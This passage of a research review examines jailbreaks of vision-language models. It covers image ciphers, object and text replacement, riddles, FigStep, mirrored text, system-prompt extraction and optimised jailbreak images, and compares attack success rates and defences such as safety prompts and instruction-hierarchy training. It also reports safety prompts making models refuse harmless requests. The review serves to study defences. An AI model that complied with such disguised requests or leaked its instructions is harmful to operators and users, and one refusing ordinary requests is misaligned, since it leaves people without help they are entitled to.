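The visual cipher replaces each word of the request with a symbol, and a second image contains a legend linking the symbols to words. The text version uses made-up words and a typed legend. Visual object replacement swaps a harmful object in a scene for something like a banana, and the model has to infer from the surroundings what was there. Visual text replacement does the same with a revealing word on a book cover, poster or sign. The text versions of both replacement attacks replace the harmful word in a sentence with a harmless one. Visual analogy riddles show two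 examples of a relationship and an incomplete third, whose missing half is the harmful concept. The text version describes a similar riddle in words.

The table gives the share of requests for which at least one attempt produced a fully compliant answer, usually out of five.

| Encoding and format | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
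| Cipher, text | 10.7% | 5.7% | 15.1% | 89.3% | 84.9% | 86.8% |
| Cipher, images | 40.9% | 8.2% | 14.5% | 97.5% | 87.4% | 86.2% |
| Replacement, text | 8.1% | 16.9% | 19.0% | 58.8% | 39.0% | 29.5% |
| Object replacement, images | 4.1% | 11.5% | 45.6% | 52.0% | 41.1% | 35.6% |
| Text replacement, images | 12.9% | 14.4% | 48.6% | 32.8% | 58.1% | 51.5% |
| Riddles, text | 39.6% | 24.5% | not run | 67.9% | 62.3% | 51.6% |
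| Riddles, images | 13.8% | 13.2% | 6.3% | 52.2% | 38.4% | 29.6% |
| FigStep | 45.9% | 3.8% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 11.3% | 49.1% |

The cipher gives the closest comparison between pictures and words, because both versions use the same request, the same kind of legend and the same instructions. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the picture version succeeded on 65 of 159 requests and the version with made-up words on 17. Nearly half of that difference came from cybercrime, where pictures succeeded on 24 of 33 requests and words on 2. Misinformation showed no difference. The gap was only a few requests on GPT-5.2 (13 with pictures, 9 with words) and on the other models except Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash complied with most requests in either format, although pictures had a clearer advantage when the attacker had only one attempt (90.6% against 74.8%).

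The replacement attacks are harder to compare, since a scene and a set of sentences give different clues. Images worked better on both Qwen models and on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the success rate more than doubled. Text worked better on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and results on Claude Haiku 4.5 were mixed. Text riddles beat visual riddles on all five models that received both.

Images did better than text in 11 of the 23 comparisons. Azulay and colleagues call the gap "systematic and broadly reproducible," but their results show only that some models are much more vulnerable to some visual encodings than to the text equivalents. Other combinations of model and encoding show no difference or the reverse.

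### FigStep and its successors

The team's rerun of FigStep also gave uneven results. It succeeded for 45.9% of requests on Claude Haiku 4.5, more than the team's own visual cipher did, but for only 3.8% on GPT-5.2. It also worked much better on Qwen3-VL-235B than on the smaller Qwen3-VL-32B. The test didn't include a typed version of FigStep, so the results show how vulnerable each model is, but not whether the image is the reason.

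Other recent tests also find that FigStep's success depends heavily on the model. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) ran it once on each of 313 requests. It succeeded 0% of the time on GPT-4o, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 13% on Qwen3-VL-8B and 29% on Gemma-3-4B, but 73% on GLM-4.1V-Thinking, an open reasoning model. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports 15% on Qwen3-VL-8B and 28% on the 2B version. Most of these rates are far below the 82.5% average that Gong and colleagues found on the open models of 2023. FigStep did better on Claude Haiku 4.5 than on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeding 33% of the time even with a single attempt in Azulay and colleagues' test. That test used different requests and judges from Chen and colleagues', but this is unlikely to account for the whole difference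 between Haiku's 33% and Sonnet's 1%.

Stronger models that refuse a request written plainly in an image may still follow it when the text is disguised. Chen and colleagues also tested the disguised-text attack from *Jailbreak Large Vision-Language Models Through Multi-Modal Linkage*. On GPT-4o, it succeeded 81% of the time with mirrored text and 83% with text in a standard computer encoding. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, neither version succeeded more than 2% of the time. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the mirrored version succeeded 90% of the time and the encoded version 41%, perhaps because a smaller model is less able to decode the text.

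A typed request alone succeeded 1.3% of the time on GPT-4o and never succeeded with an unrelated photograph added, so the mere presence of an image doesn't explain these successes. But the wording around the image also changed, and the earlier ablation of this attack found that its fictional story was effective on its own. Chen and colleagues didn't test the same story and disguised text in typed form, so their results don't separate the effect of the image from that of the wording.

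Small details of an image can also matter. CS-DJ, one of the attacks that Chen and colleagues tested, splits a request across a grid of pictures. On Gemma-3-4B, it succeeded 60% of the time with white padding around the pictures, but 41% of the time in a similar version that stretched the pictures to fill their squares. On Qwen3-VL-8B, replacing generated scenes that matched the request with scenes made for other requests lowered the success rate by about 12 points. The instruction, layout and measured visual complexity stayed the same in that experiment, so it is fairly good evidence that relevant pictures help on that model. The replacement had no clear effect on the other models in the main test.

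### Failing to read and refusing

An attack through an image can fail because the model can't decode the image, or because it decodes the request and refuses. An attack success rate counts both as failures. Better vision in future models could make these attacks succeed if they now fail mostly because models can't read them, but it would help the attacker much less if models already read the requests and refuse.

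Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) studied how failures change when an image becomes more readable in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*. They started with images of text that was very small, rotated, blurred or otherwise degraded, then optimised small pixel changes so that four embedding models would place each image closer to its text. For each kind of degradation, they used 50 prompts that had worked on both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as typed text but had failed on both as degraded images.

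Before the optimisation, GPT-4o failed to read 35 of the 50 images with 6px text and refused 10. Afterwards it failed to read 10, refused 28 and complied with one, so most of the prompts that became readable ended in refusals. Mistral-Large-3, whose refusals are weaker, misread 11 images, down from 23, and the attack success rate rose from 44% to 58%. On heavily blurred text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 14 empty responses, down from 39, and the success rate rose from 0% to 28%. Better legibility can help the attacker, but how much depends on how the model responds to text it can read.

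The paper also argues that the pixel changes weaken refusals directly. With text rotated by 90°, Claude's refusals fell from 27 to 19, and the attack's success rate rose from 0% to 22%. This evidence is weaker because the researchers chose prompts that had failed as degraded images, so a second attempt might have turned some failures into successes without any optimisation. They also didn't test random pixel changes for comparison. On Mistral-Large-3, the optimisation sometimes had the opposite effect. For images with blur, noise and low contrast, refusals rose from 1 to 7 and the success rate fell from 86% to 74%.

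Azulay and colleagues' judges labelled each answer as a refusal, a misunderstanding, partial compliance or full compliance, so their results distinguish attacks that failed because the model refused from those that failed because it misunderstood.

| Attack and model | Refusal | Misunderstanding | Full compliance | Full compliance among understood attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher, text, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.2% | 0.6% | 3.9% | 4% |
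| Cipher, images, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.8% | 37.2% | 13.5% | 21% |
| Riddles, text, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.9% | 37.1% | 22.2% | 35% |
| Riddles, images, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.8% | 67.8% | 5.4% | 17% |
| Riddles, text, Qwen3-VL-235B | 27.1% | 38.1% | 33.8% | 55% |
| Riddles, images, Qwen3-VL-235B | 12.4% | 70.4% | 16.7% | 56% |

The last column, calculated from the other figures, excludes attempts the model misunderstood. For the cipher, this strengthens the case for an alignment gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 misunderstood more than a third of the picture codes but still complied with them more often than with words, and about five times as often when counting only the attempts it understood. It might comply with more picture codes if it could read the symbols better.

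On Qwen3-VL-235B, text riddles succeeded twice as often as visual ones, but the difference disappears once misunderstandings are excluded. This fits Azulay and colleagues' explanation that visual riddles are more ambiguous. On Claude Haiku 4.5, ambiguity explains only part of the difference, because the model also complied less often with the visual riddles it understood. It was therefore more cautious with pictures in this encoding, although it was less cautious with them in another.

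These labels are imperfect. A model that recognises a harmful request may avoid it by changing the subject, and a judge who sees only the answer could mislabel that as a misunderstanding. A model may also understand only part of a request and miss the part that makes it harmful.

In *MMAligner*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked more directly whether models understood the requests they failed to refuse. They used 972 pairs of text-only and image-and-text prompts from MM-SafetyBench. When the request included an image, refusals of harmful requests fell from 83.0% to 57.0% on GPT-5.4-mini, from 69.0% to 46.9% on Gemini 3 Flash, and from 82.0% to 49.8% on the open Qwen2.5-VL.

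GPT-5.4-mini classified the two versions as having the same intent in 97% of the harmful pairs. It also sorted the answers that four open models gave when they didn't refuse. On average, 61% addressed the harmful request, 31% partly addressed it and 7% were off topic. Misunderstanding the image therefore explains few of the missing refusals on these models. The researchers didn't report the same breakdown for GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini 3 Flash as targets. The image versions also refer to the harmful subject indirectly, so the wording may contribute to the drop in refusals.

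### Refusal signals inside the model

Azulay and colleagues tentatively explain how a model could understand a harmful request without refusing it. They measured how closely Qwen3-VL-32B's internal state matched a direction associated with refusal. The match was strongest for harmful text, weaker for openly harmful images, and weakest for images in which harmless objects replaced the harmful ones.

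They also examined Qwen3-VL-8B with a logit lens, which converts the state at each layer into the words the model would favour if it stopped there. When a harmless object had replaced a dangerous one in an image, words for the dangerous object remained likely in the later layers, though not at the very end. The model may therefore still infer the harmful meaning from the scene while the signal for refusing is weak.

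Azulay and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is preliminary. The two measurements come from different models, and the prompt in the logit lens test was to name an object, not to carry out a harmful request. The refusal signal was also weak in the text version of the replacement attack, so the weakness may come from hiding the harmful word or object, whether or not an image is involved.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment provides stronger evidence because it changed the models' internal states. They found a direction that separates harmless typed requests from harmful ones that the model refused, then pushed the states of harmless image inputs along it. The four open models then refused 68–92% of those harmless inputs. They refused at most 18% after pushes of the same size in the opposite direction or an unrelated one. The refusal mechanism learned from text can therefore operate when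 an image is present, but harmful image inputs often don't move the state far enough to trigger it. In Qwen2.5-VL, 91.6% of harmful typed requests passed the estimated threshold for refusal, compared with 42.6% of the versions with images.

### What should happen as models read images better

Azulay and colleagues predict that visual attacks could become more effective, since many now fail because models can't work out what the image means. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and the picture code fit this prediction. The opposing prediction is that models will refuse more as they get better at reading images, because a model that recovers the words of a request can apply what it learned from refusing typed text. GPT-4o's response to tiny text, once it became legible, fits this one.

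*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* provides a broader comparison across ten open models. In one condition, the researchers typed a harmful request without an image. In the others, they typed a neutral request for the steps of the activity in the image, and attached either harmful text rendered as an image or a harmful picture. These are the refusal rates for some of the models:

| Model | Typed harmful request | Harmful text in an image | Harmful picture |
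|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 72.3% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 97.6% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning version | 98.5% | 93.9% | 50.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 61.7% | 10.4% |

Qwen3-VL-32B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B refused harmful text in images about as often as typed requests. This supports the prediction that the gap in refusals between typed text and text in images closes as models improve. The gap is wider for pictures, especially in the two reasoning models. This may be partly because a picture can show a harmful activity without making clear that the user wants help with it, and a model can leave out harmful details without refusing.

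A model that reads text in images accurately may still respond to it differently than to plain text. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) gave models passages that contradicted what they already knew. On both of its datasets, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the passage more consistently when it came as an image than when it came as text. The paper also moved whole harmful instructions from MM-SafetyBench into images, which raised the average attack success rate on three open models by 11.6 points over text alone.

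Some of that increase could come from adding any image at all. *Safe in Its Own Words* tested three models, including the open reasoning model MiMo-VL-7B-RL, on which moving harmful text into an image raised the attack success rate by 19 points. In the blank-image study, adding a blank image to typed harmful requests lowered the same model's refusal rate by 20 points with reasoning on and 24 points with it off. The two studies used different requests and instructions, but the 19-point increase is no larger than what a blank image might cause.

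Images can also make coded requests less effective. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) tested requests written in forms such as symbolic mathematics. Putting the coded text into an image, or leaving it as text and attaching an unrelated picture, reduced the success rate on all five frontier models. Those models had additional defences, so the result applies to the models and defences together and doesn't directly contradict the picture-code result on Claude Haiku 4.5.

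The matched comparisons of text and image requests do not yet cover the closed models released since mid-2026. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, including those from people trying to make it misbehave. This overall improvement does not show whether the difference between text and images has narrowed or widened.

A useful test on these models would add an irrelevant image to the typed request and check separately whether the model can transcribe or decode the image version. It would then compare refusals only for requests the model understood in both formats. Running the test on successive models would distinguish between the two predictions. If Azulay and colleagues are right, harmful answers should increase as misunderstandings become rarer. If better reading activates refusals learned from text, most of those misunderstandings should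 turn into refusals, as they did for GPT-4o with the 6px text.

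## System prompts as a weakness and as a defence

The attacks described so far work through the user's message and its images. In most finished products, a system prompt comes before the user's message and often tells the model what to refuse. An attacker who obtains that prompt may learn which exceptions the model allows. An operator can use the prompt to add refusals that training left out. An early paper on jailbreaking GPT-4V tested both ideas.

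### The 2023 attack on GPT-4V

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts*, hypothesised that an attacker could use a model's own instructions to work out how to persuade it to ignore them. They also expected a model to be good at attacking itself because it would understand its own safety training better than other models do. They obtained GPT-4V's system prompt and had a model turn it into jailbreak attempts, using the target's answers as feedback.

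The team tested only one task, naming real people in photographs, which OpenAI had trained GPT-4V not to do. They showed the model 100 pictures of public figures and asked for their names. Any real person's name counted as a success, even the wrong one. The table gives the attack success rate, with the share of correct names in brackets. The standard text jailbreak combines two common tricks that make refusals less likely.

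| Request | English | Chinese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Standard text jailbreak | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Automated method | 59% (52%) | 5% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Automated method, then manual edits | 99% (95%) | 82% (65%) | 54% (31%) |

The loose definition of success makes little difference in English, where most of the names were correct. The narrow task is a bigger problem, because a model can name a celebrity with just two words it has already learned, whereas help with a crime usually takes a long answer, which gives the model more chances to stop. The same method might have failed against GPT-4V on other prohibited requests.

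The automated method almost stopped working when Wu and colleagues translated its prompts into Chinese and Thai. If the prompts had worked because of their arguments, the translations should have kept much of their effect. The exact English wording may have mattered, but they also report that a paraphrase of the system prompt is enough for the attack. GPT-4V may also have refused requests about faces more readily in Chinese and Thai.

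Much of the result came from manual edits. People added a made-up scenario and the two standard tricks, which had failed without the automated method. The team didn't test the scenario without the prompts derived from the system prompt, so it is unclear how much the system prompt contributed to the 99%.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often the automated method finds a working jailbreak. One section gives about 39% within two rounds, while another gives 12% after one round and 27% after two. The 27% may count only second-round successes, since 12 and 27 add up to 39. Most runs failed on either figure, so the 59% in the table seems to describe how well a working prompt did across the photographs, not how often an attacker would find one.

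The most direct support for the hypothesis comes from an ablation in which the attacking model didn't receive the system prompt and found no working jailbreak within two rounds. However, the paper doesn't give the number of runs, and the result means little if there were fewer than about ten. If a run normally succeeds 27% of the time, five runs would all fail by chance about 21% of the time, and ten runs about 4% ($0.73^{10} \approx 0.04$).

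The ablation also removed both the secret text and the information in it about what GPT-4V refuses at once. Some of that information was already public, because OpenAI's system card described the refusal to identify people. An attacker who had read the card might have done as well as one with the stolen prompt. *Defense-to-Attack* (2025) later found that adding wording typical of a safety instruction made attacks on VLMs more successful, which suggests that an attacker may benefit from such wording without knowing the target's own prompt.

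### Leaked prompts

Security researchers treat system prompt leakage as a risk in itself. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, included it in its 2025 list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites Ogundoyin and colleagues' study of 14,904 custom GPTs, the chatbots that people build on top of ChatGPT. Users could extract the system prompt from 92.2% of them.

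A leaked system prompt can do harm without any jailbreak. The prompt may contain a password or a company's private rules, or describe tools that an attacker can misuse. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes a flaw in the coding assistant Windsurf that let attackers use details from the prompt to misuse a web-reading tool and steal confidential configuration files. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) treats extracting the prompt and jailbreaking the model as separate goals, and notes that success at one doesn't establish success at the other.

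In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a system prompt leak is often the first stage of a larger attack. For example, an attacker who learns that a model gives more detail in an educational setting can write a request that fits the exception. The team built an agent that tries different ways of asking for a system prompt, and reports success on all 41 commercial models it tested. However, the main experiments measure how well the agent extracts prompts and don't test whether jailbreaks work better afterwards.

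The 100% success rate also overstates what the agent recovered. An extraction counted as successful if different ways of asking produced similar answers. Only 2% of the results were word for word, and 29% were detailed paraphrases. The other 68% contained little more than the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful and honest. A model with no hidden prompt might give equally consistent answers by describing how it normally behaves.

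Zheng and colleagues also ran a controlled test on four frontier models, using system prompts they had written. They scored how closely the extracted text matched the real prompt, with 1 being a perfect match. The average was 0.72 with no protection and 0.68 when the prompt told the model not to reveal its contents. A long description of known extraction techniques lowered the average to 0.59. An operator should therefore assume a determined user can learn roughly what the system prompt contains.

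### Safety instructions in the system prompt

Wu and colleagues also tried the system prompt as a defence. In it, they told LLaVA-1.5 not to identify real people or guess at sensitive traits such as religion, and they tested the model with 170 photographs. On the 13B model, stored at 8 bits per weight, the prompt cut the success rate of direct requests for a name from 67.1% to 8.2%. On the 7B model at the same precision, the rate fell only from 76.5% to 63.5%.

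These were plain requests, and LLaVA-1.5 never refused them with its default prompt. The experiment shows that a system prompt can make a model refuse requests it otherwise wouldn't, at least if the model is capable enough. It doesn't show that the model would still refuse under an attack like the one the same team used on GPT-4V.

The researchers thought the 7B model was forgetting its safety prompt. Asking it about its content policy before the attack cut the success rate from 63.5% to 1.8%. But the same question also cut the rate from 76.5% to 15.3% when the model had only its default prompt, which contains no policy to remember, so the question may just make the model more cautious. *Seeing No Evil* (Li, Ren and Zhu, 2026) provides more direct evidence that models can lose track of their instructions. It found that VLMs keep drawing on the system prompt as they write an answer, and that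 successful adversarial images greatly reduce this.

Safety prompts have a mixed record against typographic attacks. Gong and colleagues used a safety prompt that told models to check images for harmful text first and refuse if they found any. With this prompt, FigStep's success rate fell from 90% to 80% on MiniGPT-4 and from 82% to 64% on CogVLM, but stayed at 92% on LLaVA-1.5. The test had only 50 questions, so the drop on MiniGPT-4 amounts to five of them.

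The same safety prompt did better on a newer model. Wang and colleagues, who developed the typographic video attack described earlier, found that Gong and colleagues' prompt cut FigStep's success rate from 24.3% to 8.1%. They also wrote a prompt that tells the model to treat video as a separate kind of input that needs strict checking, which cut the rate to 0.6%. Both prompts were less effective against Wang and colleagues' video attack. Gong and colleagues' prompt lowered its success rate from 38.8% to 35.6%, and the video-aware prompt lowered it to 26.3%. Wang and colleagues don't name the model used for these results, but it is probably Qwen2.5-VL, which has the same 38.8% rate in another of their experiments.

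The type of request can matter as much as the wording of the safety prompt. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary questions about an image with requests to locate something in it. On one set of harmful requests, a general safety prompt raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's refusal rate from 73.4% to 95.5% for ordinary questions, but from 5.3% to only 36.2% for requests to locate something. On another set, Qwen3-VL's refusal rate rose from 45.7% to 97.0% for questions, but only from 4.9% to 8.5% for requests to locate something.

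Safety prompts can also make models refuse harmless requests. In one test, a second safety prompt from the same study made Qwen3-VL refuse 43.7% of harmless questions, when it had refused none without a safety prompt. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), a benchmark of everyday dangers, found that a safety prompt brought limited gains and made Llama-3.2-Vision-11B overly sensitive. A low attack success rate therefore does not by itself show that a safety prompt works well, because a model that refuses most requests would also have a low rate.

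### Training models to rank instructions

The models of 2023 had little training in what to do when a user contradicted the system prompt. Developers now train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI ranks its own system message first, then the developer's message, then the user's, and finally the output of tools such as web search. Companies building on OpenAI's models put their instructions in the developer's message, which serves as the operator's system prompt.

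Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) define the ranking formally in *IH-Challenge*. Let $A_0$ be the set of all possible responses, and let $P_i$ be the set that the instructions of the $i$-th role allow, counting from the highest rank. $A_i$ is the set of responses that are still acceptable after the first $i$ roles. If $A_{i-1}$ and $P_i$ overlap, then $A_i = A_{i-1} \cap P_i$. Otherwise, the $i$-th role's instructions have no effect and $A_i = A_{i-1}$.

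The model follows a lower-ranked instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one. If the system message rules out instructions for making weapons, a user's request for them has no effect, however persuasive it is. The rule works only if the model detects that the request conflicts with the policy, which is harder when part of the request is in a picture.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini on simple conflicts that a program can check, such as a system message that forbids revealing a PIN and a user who tries to get it. Another model, which could see the higher-ranked instructions, wrote the users' attacks. After training, paid human testers got the model to break the rules on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2% for the original model, even though they made more attempts per task. With a safety policy in the system message, the share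 of unsafe responses on OpenAI's own tests fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The training and tests used only text.

After the training, the model followed the right instruction 95% of the time when the user contradicted the developer, up from 83%, but the rate stayed at 86% when the developer contradicted the system message. The lack of improvement in the second case matters for attackers with API access, who write the developer's message themselves and so face only the model's refusal training, the provider's own instructions and any filters outside the model.

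In *Seeing Through Conflicts*, Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026) extended this kind of training to images. They started with 7,192 examples unrelated to safety. In each, a system prompt sets a simple rule, such as a required number of paragraphs, and the user's request either fits the rule or conflicts with it. In one version of the training, they rendered half of the user requests as typographic images.

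They then tested two sizes of Qwen3-VL on FigStep and on two versions of the attack from *Jailbreak Large Vision-Language Models Through Multi-Modal Linkage*. One version splits the request between image and text, and the other also mirrors the text in the image. The trained models had the same safety prompt as the untrained ones, so the last two rows for each model show the effect of adding training to the prompt. The figures are attack success rates, and those for mirrored text exclude requests that the model failed to decode.

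| Model and defence | FigStep | Split request | Mirrored text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, no defence | 28.0% | 29.0% | 11.2% |
| Safety prompt | 13.8% | 27.0% | 21.6% |
| Safety prompt, text training | 9.8% | 11.2% | 29.2% |
| Safety prompt, text and image training | 0.0% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no defence | 4.2% | 13.2% | 24.3% |
| Safety prompt | 0.0% | 11.4% | 10.6% |
| Safety prompt, text training | 0.0% | 5.4% | 17.6% |
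| Safety prompt, text and image training | 0.0% | 4.4% | 15.3% |

The safety prompt halved FigStep's success rate on the 4B model and reduced it to zero on the 8B model, but hardly affected split requests, even though it mentioned them. It told the models to treat text in images as part of the user's request, to judge any hidden instruction by its decoded meaning, and to refuse harmful requests even in fiction or games. With the safety prompt, 95% of the 8B model's reasoning on split requests included how the request related to the system prompt. In some of the failures, the reasoning identified the possible conflict, but the model still gave a harmful answer.

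Training made a much larger difference to split requests, and most of the benefit came from text examples alone. Much of the ranking learned from text therefore carries over to images, as the refusal direction did in the studies of models' internal states. Training on conflicts with the system prompt also seems to matter more than training on images, since a 4B model trained only on images whose requests fit the system prompt still complied with 22.6% of split requests.

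Mirrored text doesn't fit this pattern. The safety prompt nearly doubled the attack's success rate on the 4B model, and on the 8B model the prompt worked better without the training. However, the untrained 8B model with the safety prompt failed to decode 22.8% of the mirrored requests, compared with 4.8% after text and image training. If those requests count as failed attacks, the success rates are about 8% without training and 15% with it, so the trained model still did worse. The automatic judge agreed with human raters only 80% of the time, which makes small differences in the table unreliable.

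The defences had mixed effects on harmless requests. On a set of memes, the safety prompt cut the 8B model's attack success rate from 15.2% to 0.4%, and the model completed more harmless requests. On a set of text jailbreaks, combining the safety prompt with the text and image training cut the rate from 59.5% to 18.9%, but the share of harmless requests the model completed fell from 96.0% to 87.2%.

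Models give typed instructions more weight than instructions in images. *Render Before Reading* (2026) gave six models a typed instruction and a conflicting one in an image, such as requests for a sentence about a cat and a sentence about a dog. The models followed the typed instruction between 2 and 300 times as often as the one in the image. This preference may not help a typed safety prompt against a typographic jailbreak, because the safety prompt also has to compete with the attacker's typed message, which usually tells the model to follow the image. The study didn't test this, as it used no system prompt.

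### Whether secrecy matters

If a system prompt protects a model only while it is secret, extracting it seriously threatens the model's refusals. Some developers evidently don't rely on secrecy. xAI has published the system prompt of its Grok models, and Guo and colleagues assume in their training that an attacker can read the rules. A model that reliably ranks its instructions should refuse a prohibited request even when the user can quote the policy.

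Wu and colleagues' ablation is still the main evidence that knowing the system prompt helps an attacker jailbreak a VLM. A better experiment would give the same attacking model one of four things: no information, the developer's public usage policy, the target's real system prompt, or a realistic system prompt from another product. The target and the number of queries would stay the same, and the requests would cover several kinds of harm, in text and in images. The researchers would report the share of all runs that succeed, counting runs that never find a working jailbreak as failures.

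Keeping the system prompt secret helps prevent jailbreaks if attackers with the real prompt do clearly better than those with the public policy. If the two groups do equally well, secrecy adds little protection against jailbreaks, although it may still protect passwords or business information. If a prompt from another product works just as well as the real one, attackers are benefiting from the style of a system prompt rather than its contents. Running this comparison before and after instruction-ranking training would show whether the training removes any advantage the real prompt gives.

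## The case that jailbreak images do not transfer between models

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether jailbreak images optimised on surrogate models also work on other models. Their images jailbroke every VLM they attacked directly but hardly ever worked on another one. There had been good reasons to expect the images to transfer. Adversarial images made for one image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into categories, often fool others. Text strings optimised with GCG on open language models had jailbroken GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard. Several teams had also used optimised images to jailbreak open VLMs whose weights they had.

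### More than 40 models and almost no transfer

The team optimised one image for many requests at once. Let $q_n$ be a harmful request, $r_n$ an answer that is both harmful and useful, and $p_m$ the probability that the attacked model $m$ assigns to that answer. The optimisation looks for the image $I$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(I) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{m}\log p_m(r_n \mid q_n, I).$$

The loss is low only when every attacked model is likely to give the harmful answer to every request. The user types the request in plain text, so the image, unlike a FigStep image, doesn't have to show anything readable.

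The researchers used more than 40 open VLMs, mostly from Prismatic, a collection of models with different vision encoders, language models and training. They built 18 of the models by combining six language models with three choices of vision encoder. If an image transferred more easily between models that share a component, they should have been able to detect it with this set.

Claude 3 Opus rated how harmful and useful each answer was on a scale from 1 to 5, which the team converted to 0–100%. These percentages are average ratings, not attack success rates, so 87.5% means an average of 4.5 out of 5. The team also tried two other automatic judges but dropped them because they often disagreed with the researchers' judgements.

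The team first attacked 30 VLMs one at a time. Every attack succeeded in fewer than 500 optimisation steps, whether or not the language model had safety training. None of the images transferred, even to VLMs with the same vision encoder or the same language model. Starting from a photograph instead of random noise made no difference, and neither did changing the set of requests.

The team then optimised one image against each of three groups of eight VLMs. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, even on requests not used in the optimisation, but failed on every model outside the group. Much longer optimisation didn't improve transfer. Jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one, which suggests that requiring an image to work on all eight barely narrowed the choice of images.

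Strong refusals can't explain these failures. None of the VLMs had safety training after vision was added, and some were built on language models that had no safety training either.

### Transfer between near-copies

The team then tested transfer between nearly identical VLMs, where it should be easiest. Four Prismatic models started with the same vision encoder, language model and randomly initialized connector. One was trained on the LLaVA-1.5 instruction data, and the other three on that data plus one or two further datasets. An image made for the first model raised the average rating on the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%.

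Further training weakened the effect. The team made a jailbreak image for a VLM that had gone through its training data once, then tried it on later versions of the same model. After three passes through the data, the rating was about 40%, compared with roughly 30% with no attack.

An image made for a VLM trained in one stage had no effect on a counterpart that started from identical parts but was trained in two. The added first stage, which some developers such as the Qwen Team use and others skip, trains only the connector. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore conclude that the way visual information enters the language model is critical to transfer. Extra training also weakened transfer in the experiment with later versions, but did not eliminate it.

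Finally, the team attacked groups of these near-copies and tested the resulting images on one they had left out. Transfer improved as the group grew from one model to two and then eight.

| Attacked model or models | Target | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|
| One VLM | A different VLM | Little or none |
| Eight different VLMs | A VLM outside the group | Little or none |
| One VLM | Same starting parts, additional training data | Rating rises from about 15% to 40–60% |
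| One VLM after one pass through its data | The same VLM after three passes | About 40%, against 30% without the attack |
| One-stage VLM | Two-stage version | None |
| Eight near-copies | Another near-copy | Close to the highest possible rating |
| Eight near-copies | Two-stage version | None |

These exceptions are of little use against a closed model, because the attacker would need several models nearly identical to it. They matter more for companies that adapt a public model and keep the result private. Even then, plain optimised images may fail against the private model. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that such images rarely transferred from Qwen2-VL to fine-tuned versions of it, although a method that imitated the effects of fine-tuning exploited weaknesses those versions had inherited.

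Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that transferable images are impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more elaborate optimisation methods, and they didn't test any closed models.

### An earlier claim of transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues' result contradicts an earlier paper by Niu and colleagues, who optimised images against three versions of MiniGPT-4 and reported that they transferred to four other open VLMs. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement comes from how the two teams counted successes. Niu and colleagues counted any answer as a success unless it began with a listed refusal phrase, so nonsense could count as a jailbreak. They also didn't report success rates without the adversarial image. Their success rate of about 25% on the original LLaVA is close to what Schaeffer and colleagues saw on their own VLMs with no attack.

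One example especially weakens the earlier evidence for transfer. Niu and colleagues had shown LLaVA writing a fake news article in response to a transferred image, but Schaeffer and colleagues got almost the same article when they sent the same request without an image. This doesn't prove that none of the earlier images transferred.

### Fusion models

Fusion models, unlike the VLMs in these experiments, learn from text and images together from the start and convert both into tokens. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, 2024) attacked Chameleon, a family of fusion models from Meta, to test whether images transfer better when a model has no separate connector.

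Chameleon turns an image into 1,024 vectors and replaces each one with an entry from a fixed list of image tokens. This blocks gradients, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the token the same. The researchers trained a small network, called a shortcut, to approximate the replacement step smoothly, and computed gradients through it. One version of the shortcut produces vectors that go directly into the main model, and the other produces a blend of image tokens.

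The team optimised images and text strings on Chameleon-7B, then tested them with 80 new requests. The table gives the attack success rates when the optimisation used ten other requests.

| Attack made on Chameleon-7B | Chameleon-7B | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
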